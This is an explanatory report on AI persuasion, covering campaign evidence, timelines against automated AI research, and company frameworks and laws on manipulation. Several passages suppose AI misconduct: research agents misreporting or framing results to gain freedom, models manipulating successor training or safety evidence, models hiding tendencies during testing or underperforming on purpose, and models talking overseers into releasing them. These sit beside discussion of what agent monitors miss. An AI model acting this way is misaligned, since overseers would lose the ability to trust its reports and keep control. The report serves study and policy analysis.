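Linch rated AI between the median human and the median professional in October 2026. He based this less on the experiments than on an overall impression, held with moderate uncertainty, that AI persuasion is uncommon and has had little effect in the world, with some notable exceptions. This impression could be misleading if campaigns are using AI badly or if researchers can't see its effects.

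Weak ability in conversation is the least convincing explanation, because the models in the eight-week experiment were very persuasive when people talked with them about basic income. But persuasion also includes getting strangers to start talking. A human canvasser who could win every argument would still be a poor canvasser if 98 out of 100 people refused to talk to them. The text campaigns give no sign that AI is good at starting conversations.

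Slow adoption explains part of the gap. In a March 2026 survey of American political consultants, AAPC (2026) found that 57% used AI daily, but mostly for internal tasks. Convos, the company that helped build the Wisconsin chatbot, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025, and by July 2026 it had reached about half of its target of 100 for the year. Campaigns may also improve as they gather data. According to *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid 2026), the data AI companies collected in this election will help them aim future ads at very specific audiences. But slow adoption can't explain why AI-generated ads had so little visible effect, because campaigns adopted them quickly.

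Detection has also been poor for years. Before the 2024 presidential election, Brookings and several other groups built databases of AI-generated election content. Most had fewer than 100 examples, and even the largest, with just under 500, was far from representative. The cases people noticed were often stunts. The Social Science Research Council describes three presidential candidates in that election whose campaigns offered chatbot versions of them. All three candidates got wide media coverage and lost.

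Better monitoring would not be enough to reveal an effect as small as 0.03 points. If people's opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, comparing people who got the texts with people who didn't would require nearly 16 million survey answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A campaign could learn much more by randomly assigning the people who reply to a chatbot that argues its case or one that discusses a neutral topic. If 15% of them stay engaged and move by 10 points, the average effect among everyone who replied is 1.5 points. Detecting that would require about 6,300 people in each group, and the Wisconsin chatbot got almost that many replies.

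The explanations also lead to different predictions. If slow adoption is the main cause, the effects should grow by the 2028 elections even if the models hardly improve, because more campaigns will have learned to use them. If the main cause is that AI is bad at getting attention, campaign texts should keep failing, while assistants that people already consult could become more influential as more people use them. If the main problem is that the effects are hard to detect, randomised tests by campaigns should find effects that can't be seen in election results.

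## Whether dangerous persuasion would arrive before automated research

Company boards choose how much AI research to automate, and governments can require outside inspection or a pause. An AI that becomes dangerously persuasive while people are still making these decisions could change them. If AI becomes that persuasive only after it has automated research, persuasion will be only one of its dangerous abilities, because the same AI could also design weapons, break into computers and build its own successor.

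### How long a lead would matter

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes puts the cut-off at the point where AI is so capable that the outcome depends mostly on whether alignment has worked. By then, AI can make plans that span several months and different kinds of work, well enough to do 90% of a chief executive's job, and is either widely used or superintelligent at something strategically important, such as hacking. She treats persuasion after that point as a separate problem only if developers have solved alignment in the narrow sense.

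The head start that persuasion needs over automated research depends on who has to be persuaded. Barnes expected AI companions and assistants to take several years to spread and affect a society, so she thought they mattered only if AI progress was fairly slow. Persuading a few people who already consult the AI could take weeks. If persuasion arrived six months before automated research, companion bots could hardly reshape public opinion, but an AI adviser might still sway a company's board before it voted to let AI run the research.

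### Fast and slow feedback

Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. This works best when scoring is quick and reliable, as it is for code that a computer can test.

A developer can also score a conversation quickly by asking listeners for their opinion afterwards, but this score is noisy. Some people change their opinion for reasons unrelated to the argument, and others say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Suppose one way of arguing is better than another by 1 point on a 100-point scale, and individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points. The developer would then need about 6,300 conversations for each way of arguing to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If participants earn $20 an hour and each conversation takes ten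 minutes, paying them for both sets costs about $42,000.

Lasting changes in belief are harder to measure. If only a quarter of the difference remains after three months, the developer needs sixteen times as many conversations, which would cost about $670,000 plus the cost of contacting everyone again. A large AI company could easily afford that. The delay is the bigger obstacle, because a developer can run only four three-month rounds a year, while a coding model can get thousands of scored attempts overnight. However, a company could test many variations in each round. Barnes also expected the data to become easier to collect once people talked to AI characters regularly.

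Barnes still thought persuasion might come several years before long-term planning. A persuasive conversation lasts minutes or hours, so a model doesn't have to plan far ahead. Even if training rewards the model based on the listener's opinion several days later, she argued, persuasion is much easier to learn than acting in the world for days or years. The model can start by imitating skilled humans, and the listener's expressed attitude gives an early hint of how well it is doing.

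The rival argument is that AI will master mathematics and programming first, because computers can check the answers. Results since 2021 mostly support it. Chen and colleagues note that between June 2024 and December 2025, the best models' score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems, rose from 1% to 41%. METR found that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans, was doubling every four months. At that pace, it would grow from five hours to forty in a year. Barnes's gap depended on long tasks staying difficult for AI, but long programming tasks are quickly getting easier for it.

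But AI research is only partly checkable. A researcher may not learn for months whether a new direction was a good choice, so the skill of choosing directions is harder to train with reinforcement learning. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest tests, which included some tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two of the results: models designed new tests of AI ability, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

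The gap seems to be closing. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". But fully automating research requires at least one skill that is about as hard to check as lasting persuasion. The advantage research gets from fast feedback may therefore apply mostly to coding and experiments, and much less to deciding which experiments are worth running.

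### Two forecasts, some years later

In October 2023, Altman predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, "which may lead to some very strange outcomes". Tadepalli quotes this as evidence that people at the top of the industry worry about persuasion.

If beating champion debaters in text conversations counts as superhuman persuasion, the first half of Altman's forecast came true within 32 months. AI was not yet superhuman in general, since it was worse than people at tasks such as judging philosophical arguments. Superhuman persuasion has not arrived by Linch's stricter standard, which covers diplomacy, relationships and movement-building. Altman gave no date and didn't define "well before", so nobody can score the forecast precisely.

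Altman's forecast also compares persuasion with general intelligence rather than with automated research. In *AI 2027*, AI becomes vastly better than humans at AI research a month before it surpasses them at everything else. If that gap were two years and superhuman persuasion arrived halfway through it, Altman would be right, but persuasion would come too late to affect whether companies automated research.

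In 2021, Barnes estimated the chance that each kind of persuasion would become technically possible at least a year before long-horizon strategic planning, given about $100 million of effort beyond general progress in machine learning.

| Kind of persuasion | Chance in 2021 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent: half of people come to trust an AI above other sources, despite a warning that it may lie | 15% | Warned people still shift their opinions somewhat, which is far short of this |
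| Companion bot with the influence of a charismatic partner | 30% | Many people form attachments to chatbots, but no trial shows influence on that scale |
| Assistant bot that people trust above friends and let filter their news | 30% | People readily follow AI advice, but how many would let it filter most of what they read is unclear |

Some of her technical expectations have held up well. She thought convincing conversation and video would be well developed in about five years, and by 2024 criminals could fake a video call well enough to steal $25 million from Arup. The influence she expected from them is harder to find. The covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment barely changed its users' views, although the test was mild and the chatbot wasn't designed to win affection.

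It is too early to say whether the forecasts were right, because AI does not yet appear able to plan strategically over months at the level Barnes described. If assistant bots with this much influence became possible at the end of 2026, the event she gave a 30% probability would happen only if AI remained unable to plan at that level until the end of 2027. Faster progress in AI research makes such a year-long gap less likely, even if she was right about how easy persuasion is to train.

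### How much of AI research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated how much of the company's AI research and development Claude led. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the share was 26% in August, up from 1% in March. AI worked with humans on more than 90% of the research, but none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. The 26% is a rough figure because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

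METR's assessment, published in November, measured results instead of who led the work. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR found that Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

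The doubling may hold only for well-specified tasks that a computer or language model can grade. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives METR's overall range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and points out that the acceleration is clear only with models that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report also keep outsiders from checking much of this.

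A doubling of progress would mean that AI had made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) works through the steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

1. Progress comes from both more computing power and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
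2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and the computing power is unchanged, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's answer. But their reports are weak support for that answer, because people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Different assumptions in the second step would also change the result a lot. For example, if labour mattered twice as much as experiments, the range would be about 2.8 to 5.2 times instead of 4 to 9.

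Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also credits AI with part of the lab's recent progress. In an interview published on 29 November 2026, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing abilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and links it to more frequent launches. An executive's remark is weaker evidence of a speed-up than METR's assessment, which drew on internal data. More frequent launches don't prove a speed-up either, since a company can release smaller improvements more often.

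### Why Linch became less confident

Linch wrote most of his case for worrying about persuasion before METR published its assessment. He then added a note saying that METR's assessment and several responses, including Cotra's, had made him think superhuman persuasion was somewhat less likely to be developed or deployed before fully automated AI research. He still thought that much of his analysis pointed in the right direction.

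He does not explain his reasoning, but nothing in the new evidence suggests that persuasion is harder than he thought. The expected date for full automation of research seems to have moved closer. Suppose that superhuman persuasion is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next five years. If full automation of research is four years away, persuasion has an 80% chance of coming first. If it is three years away, the chance is 60%.

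This calculation overstates the change if the two dates are linked. Faster AI research should also bring dangerous persuasion forward, to the extent that persuasion depends on general ability rather than on waiting months to see whose minds a conversation changed. But METR measured the acceleration mainly on tasks with clear answers, and progress on those tasks should bring automated research forward more than persuasion.

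There may be little time before AI research is automated. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. A developer that waited five months to measure each round of lasting persuasion could finish only two rounds by then. But Todd's extrapolation is uncertain, because the share of research that Claude leads has been above 1% for only a few months and the last parts to be automated will probably be the hardest. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check.

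Others think AI may already have crossed an important threshold. In the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks the company already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

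If research becomes fully automated by 2028, people will make most of the decisions about it while AI is roughly as persuasive as it is now. This lowers the danger from a superhuman persuader, but a system that people already trust could still affect those decisions through ordinary persuasion, without any further progress.

### If both arrive together

The order matters less if the same AI both automates research and persuades people. KSL reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Staff have to rely on what such agents tell them, because nobody could directly follow the work of 30,000 agents. An agent that wanted more freedom could describe a worrying result as a bug, or give the strongest evidence for the experiment it preferred.

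Anthropic screens every action the agents take. In August, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A screen like this can stop an agent from copying a secret file, but it is less likely to catch a report that leaves out an inconvenient result, because writing reports is part of the agent's job. Research and persuasion would then become dangerous in the same place and at the same time. A developer that had planned to deal with persuasion after automating research would have waited too long.

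Models may also become more persuasive without anyone working on persuasion. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability made models substantially more persuasive on political questions. In their first experiment, they gave half of the chatbots no advice on how to persuade, and the chatbots accepted the task in every conversation.

General ability can't be the whole explanation. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported a score of 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many fields. That was about twice the score previously reported for OpenAI's o3. Yet on immigration, Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four models in that experiment, raising support by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. The way companies train models to behave probably accounts for some of this, as it seems to for the two versions of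 GPT-4o. A training change made for other reasons could therefore make a model much more persuasive while its research abilities hardly changed.

Tadepalli also argues that persuasion is one of the few tasks without clear answers in which researchers can compare test results with real-world results. If AI wins debates in tests but changes few minds outside them, then progress on checkable tasks may also fail to carry over to the parts of AI research that depend on judgment. In that case, persuasion and automated research would stall at a similar point, and neither would arrive long before the other.

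Campaign chatbots are only partly comparable to research agents. The chatbots fail mostly because strangers don't reply to them, but an employer reads what its research agent produces. An assistant whose user already listens is a closer comparison. Evidence is missing on how such an assistant influences its user over months or years, but AI companies will be able to collect it from their own staff while their models take over more of the research.

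## How company frameworks and laws treat persuasion

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a framework with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company has promised extra safeguards. All three have thresholds for automated AI research. Only Google has one for persuasion, which it describes as exploratory.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In its first framework (December 2023), OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and rated models from "low" to "critical" on each. A model would be critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. That is well beyond Linch's superhuman tier, in which the AI still fails to persuade many people. OpenAI promised not to release any model that was still rated "high" after safeguards.

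In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" risk overall because it scored medium on persuasion and low in every other category. The company had compared the model's political articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The AI was no more persuasive on average, but it did better in 3 of 12 comparisons.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, released in April 2025, tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A second list, which doesn't include persuasion either, covers risks that OpenAI studies but doesn't yet track, such as models deliberately underperforming in tests.

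OpenAI's announcement *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will handle persuasion outside the framework, through measures that include its Model Spec (a document describing how its models should behave), a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. OpenAI now tracks a risk under the framework only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

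Of OpenAI's requirements for tracking a risk, persuasion is probably least likely to meet those on severity and speed. OpenAI defines "severe" harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most harm from persuasion is smaller, slower and partly reversible, since voters misled in one election can vote differently in the next. AI self-improvement doesn't kill anyone directly either, but OpenAI tracks it because of what it could lead to. Linch argues for worrying about persuasion on the same grounds. If an AI talked a company's board into giving up control of its research, the decision might be irreversible.

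Reactions to OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its Preparedness Framework were mixed. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider issue for society and regulators. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the removal the big change he was "definitely not okay with". He had considered persuasion one of the best parts of the first framework because other companies' frameworks lacked it.

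OpenAI's response to its Astra models shows what a company may do when a model approaches a tracked threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that the models might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then required its strictest security for work involving Astra and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until they met the new standard. A test showing that Astra was extraordinarily persuasive would not have triggered these measures, because OpenAI no longer has a threshold for persuasion.

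In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to revise its framework to combine monitoring, alignment and security, but did not mention persuasion. The new monitoring looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. It could easily miss an agent that talks a researcher into running an unwise experiment.

OpenAI has also updated the Model Spec, one of the places where it now handles persuasion. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the versions that November and found the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

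### Google's exploratory threshold

Google added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework. Google DeepMind (2025) presented the threshold as one of the main changes in the third version of its own framework. A Google representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations for this risk, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

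Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this is reasonably likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. A large effect in a survey would therefore not be enough. Google would also need a plausible account of how the model could cause severe harm, and strategists have mostly not written threat models of this kind.

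Google tests how close a new frontier model is to each threshold before the model's first public release. It also sets an earlier "alert threshold", meant to warn that a model may cross the main one before the next round of tests. If a model reached the manipulation threshold, Google would have to produce a safety case, a documented argument that its safeguards had made the risk acceptable, before releasing the model widely.

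Google would also protect the model against theft. In April 2026 it raised the recommended security for this threshold from level 2 to "level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI research and level 4 for models that can fully automate it. Google says it did not go higher for manipulation because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. These are reasonable points about propaganda aimed at the public, but they apply less well to an AI that needs to persuade a small committee within days.

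The framework also lets Google consider what other companies' models can do. If a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. This matters more for persuasion than for most dangers, because many models are already good at it. If ten companies release equally persuasive models, each could correctly say that its own makes little difference, although together they have made skilled persuasion available to everyone.

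Google classes manipulation as misuse, so it requires safeguards against it only before a model's external release. It thinks background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with employees who might misuse a manipulative model. For automated research, Google also requires safeguards for risky uses inside the company.

### Anthropic's indirect approach

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has no persuasion threshold. In an earlier version, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but thought the ability was too poorly understood to make commitments about it. The current policy covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to Anthropic's Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and to the company's research on AI's effects on society.

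Manipulation still appears in the policy as something a misaligned AI might do. One threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage their work in ways that make a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. Later it may apply to AI used in governments. This resembles the story of the politician and the AI adviser, but Anthropic starts with the AI's position and its willingness to deceive, and treats persuasive skill as only one part of the problem.

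Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more specific. A model crosses it in either of two ways:

- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI progress has doubled or is about to, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81.

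For this threshold, Anthropic recommends that every developer guard against its own staff, including its chief executive. It also warns that AI might by then be doing much of the analysis behind safety decisions, so developers should consider whether the AI has manipulated the evidence. But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if its competitors don't. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company instead commits at this threshold to pursuing the goals in its published safety roadmap, which it describes as public goals, "not hard commitments".

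| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | April 2025, with a revision promised in August 2026 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Persuasion threshold | None since April 2025 | Exploratory, for manipulation that could cause severe harm | None |
| Tests tied to that threshold | None | Experiments with people | None |
| Main safeguards against persuasion | Model Spec, usage rules, misuse investigations | Security level 2+ and a safety case before wide release, once a model reaches the threshold | Usage Policy, tests for deceptive or manipulative behaviour |
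| AI research thresholds | AI as useful as giving every researcher a mid-career engineer; then fully automated research | Substantially faster AI progress; then automating the work of any research team | Replacing all its researchers, or doubling AI progress |
| Main safeguards at those thresholds | Stronger security; then a halt to development until adequate safeguards exist | Security level 3, then level 4, plus checks on risky internal use | Monitoring of all AI development, ambitious security research, outside review |

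Even a written threshold leaves a company a lot of freedom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because words such as "severe" and "acceptable" often had no measurable meaning. Google's manipulation threshold has the same problem, since outsiders can't tell what result would cross it. Anthropic and Google have revised their frameworks since then, so the scores may be out of date.

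### What companies test before release

Google runs the most direct tests of manipulation. In the design Google DeepMind (2026) published in March, researchers record participants' attitudes and then randomly assign each participant to one of three conditions. One group gets information without AI, another talks to a model with a hidden goal, and the third talks to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Afterwards, the researchers measure attitudes again and give participants a chance to act on them.

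The study involved more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, money and health. The model could manipulate people when instructed to, but its success depended on the subject and the country. How often it used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. To judge the danger, a company therefore has to measure how people's beliefs and choices change, rather than count manipulative sentences in transcripts.

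Google ran similar tests on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and on Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. It concluded that both models changed beliefs more than the comparison without AI, but that neither reached the alert threshold. The framework doesn't include an effect size for that threshold, so readers can't check whether the models fell below it.

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly report on behaviour related to persuasion. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it measured how often the model flattered or deceived users, and that October it added emotional reliance to its pre-release tests. Anthropic tests whether its models flatter users or try to manipulate them. These tests show whether a model tends to behave badly, but not how persuasive it would be if someone instructed it to deceive, or if it hid its tendencies during testing.

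In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai AI Laboratory used a cheaper method. They had language models try to persuade other language models and measured how far the targets' stated opinions moved. Among the ten newly released models they tested, those trained to reason at length were much more persuasive than earlier generations. They also trained models to resist persuasion, which reduced the shift in opinion by up to 62% without harming the models' general abilities.

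The drawback is that a model may change its answer because its training rewarded agreeing with users, a weakness people don't share in the same form. Training that protects AI systems from one another also does nothing directly for a person talking to a persuasive chatbot. It could still help as companies give more work to teams of AI agents, where one bad agent might persuade the others to do something harmful.

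The first version of the Shanghai report, from July 2025, also tested persuasion on people and sorted models into zones for each risk. It put most models in the yellow zone for persuasion, which calls for stronger safeguards, but found that none had reached that zone for uncontrolled AI research.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was less alarming. It found that AI-generated content could be as persuasive as human writing in experiments, and that manipulation with AI had occurred in the real world but was not widespread. It predicted that such manipulation would increase as models improved. The report came out in February, four months before AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers, so its comparison with humans is out of date. Its finding that real-world manipulation was not widespread still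 fits the evidence from the midterms. The report classes manipulation under malicious use and discusses excessive trust in AI separately, as a risk to human autonomy. This division makes it easy to miss cases in which a trusted AI misleads people even though no one is using it maliciously.

### Europe's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct legal limit on AI persuasion. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", if several other conditions also hold:

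- The aim or the effect is to materially distort how a person or group behaves.
- The system does this by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
- It leads them to a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The article separately bans exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

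Because of the words "or the effect", the ban can apply even if the company didn't intend the harm. In principle, it could cover a chatbot that learned to deceive people because deception won approval during training, although lawyers could dispute whether the technique was "purposeful". The ban doesn't cover an AI that changes minds with accurate facts and sound arguments, however persuasive it is, so it would leave out Binder's honest dealmaker and many of the conversations in the experiments.

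The politician whose AI adviser lies about a colleague would have a reasonable case, because the AI used deception and the politician dismissed someone they would otherwise have kept. But they would first have to discover the lie, and then show significant harm. The ban would be less useful in some of the situations that worry strategists most. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so it may not protect a developer's own staff from an unreleased model.

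### Harmful manipulation in the European code

The Act also requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. The code requires every signatory to address four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

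The code's description of manipulation covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". Most rules about AI persuasion concern voters or consumers, but this one would also include an AI that influenced a minister or a company's board. The code also draws attention to long conversations and to influence that people can't reasonably detect.

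Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to evaluate their models for manipulation, define risk levels and decide in advance which are acceptable. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed. Meta refused, but it still has to meet the AI Act's requirements another way.

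OpenAI therefore has to address persuasion again. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, covers harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Anthropic likewise says it will address legal requirements beyond its own policy in separate documents. Manipulation assessments are required in Europe, but someone who read only the two companies' best-known frameworks would conclude that neither company has to do them.

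It is harder to tell how much the assessments change. The code requires companies to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so regulators may see more than the public does. A signatory could set its acceptable level of manipulation so high that no foreseeable model would reach it. Whether that happens depends on how strictly the code is interpreted by the AI Office, which has had enforcement powers for only four months.

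### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. As Stelling and colleagues note, a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most persuasion. It requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have done one of these things:

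- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evaded the control of its developer or user

An AI swinging a national election would not meet this definition, even if it deceived millions of people. Neither would a $2 billion theft by a fraudster using AI, because a human would be directing the AI. The law counts "theft by false pretense" as theft, so it could cover an AI that swindled people on its own, but only if a single incident cost them more than $1 billion. The fake video call that cost Arup $25 million would not qualify, because humans ran the scheme and the loss was too small.

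The third item, evading control, is the most relevant to AI takeover, since it might well cover a model that talked its overseers into releasing it. SB 53 also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state, including a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The incident must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Large developers also have to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally. California's law therefore addresses AI that deceives its own developer to some extent, but it has almost nothing on AI that manipulates the public.

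OpenAI uses its governance framework to comply with both the European code and California's SB 53. If OpenAI broke the framework's promises about manipulation, California might try to fine it, but OpenAI might reply that it wrote that part only for Europe, and nobody has tested the question in court.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader than California's law in one way. It covered AI that acted without meaningful human intervention and committed almost any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, if the result was at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Those crimes would have included many kinds of fraud and coercion. Amendments in 2026 brought the definition close to California's, so RAISE also leaves out most persuasion.

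### Usage policies or thresholds

The main argument for leaving persuasion to usage policies is that the harm depends on what persuasion is used for. The skill that raised donations to Save the Children could also raise money for a fake charity. Restricting help with nerve agents affects very few honest customers, but making a model worse at persuasion would make it less useful to teachers, doctors and anyone writing a job application. A usage policy can instead ban particular uses, such as secret political campaigns, and the company can close the accounts of people who break it.

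Google DeepMind's results partly support this argument. A model that is good at manipulating people about investments may be poor at manipulating them about health, so a company that relies on a single persuasion score could misjudge the model in both areas. And if persuasion usually does its damage slowly, investigators have time to find and stop those responsible.

Usage policies are rules for customers. They don't stop a company from using its own model to win over legislators or its own board, because the company writes the rules and decides when to enforce them. They also have no direct effect on a misaligned model, which won't follow the terms of service, and closing a customer's account doesn't stop an agent that works for the developer. Companies also enforce these policies after someone has begun to misuse a model, which may be too late if the target is one official making one decision.

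A persuasion threshold doesn't automatically solve these problems. Google has one, but its safeguards are aimed at outsiders who misuse a released model. Anthropic pays more attention to models that manipulate their own developers, even though it has no such threshold. Whether a company's rules cover its own staff and AI systems therefore matters more than whether it has a threshold.

Supporters of Anthropic's approach could justify not measuring persuasive ability separately only if the company can show that the model is well aligned and so won't misuse it. But Anthropic accepts that early arguments for safety may rest heavily on what a model can't do. To argue that a model couldn't talk its overseers into ignoring a warning, the company would have to know how persuasive the model is with people who already trust it, which none of the published tests measure.

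## Which decisions would change if persuasion were central

Companies mostly test persuasion on strangers, in conversations that last a few minutes. If persuasion were central to their planning, they would also test it on people who have relied on an AI for months, and on the kinds of people who make important decisions about AI.

### Testing people who already trust an AI

A developer could pay 2,000 people to use an assistant for ten minutes every weekday for six months. In the last week, half of them would get financial advice from that assistant and half from one they had never used. Both assistants would recommend the worse of two savings accounts, and researchers would record how many people in each group chose it. Participants would agree beforehand that some advice might be wrong, and would learn the truth before they lost any money.

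At $20 an hour, payments would total about $870,000. With 1,000 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-percentage-point difference in the share who chose the worse account. A large AI company could easily afford this, but it might replace the model before the six months ended. A permanent group of participants would solve most of that problem, because they could keep their assistant while the developer swapped in each new model.

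Officials are harder to recruit. Suppose 200 former officials each spend three hours, at $200 an hour, deciding whether a fictional government should let an AI run part of its power grid. Half get an AI adviser that plays down a serious fault, and the other half get only the documents. Paying the officials would cost $120,000, and the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points between the two groups' approval rates. That is too coarse for studying advertisements, but an AI that could change the votes of one in five officials would be a serious concern.

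The developer would also need to know how persuasive someone could make the model. Training a copy to persuade would be the best way to find out, but the developer would then have to guard that copy as carefully as any other dangerous system.

Sceptics have as much reason as anyone to want these trials. A finding that a familiar assistant was no more persuasive than a new one would support their view much more strongly than unanswered campaign texts do.

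### Training on more than approval

Developers already score their models on more than user approval, so the change would be in how much each score counts. Take the earlier quarrel, in which answers that sided with the user won 20 percentage points more approval, and suppose the user's sister is right. A developer could add a grader who judges which side is right. If correctness makes up a share c of the total score, and the grader is right with probability g, the honest answer scores higher when:

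c × (2g − 1) > (1 − c) × 0.2

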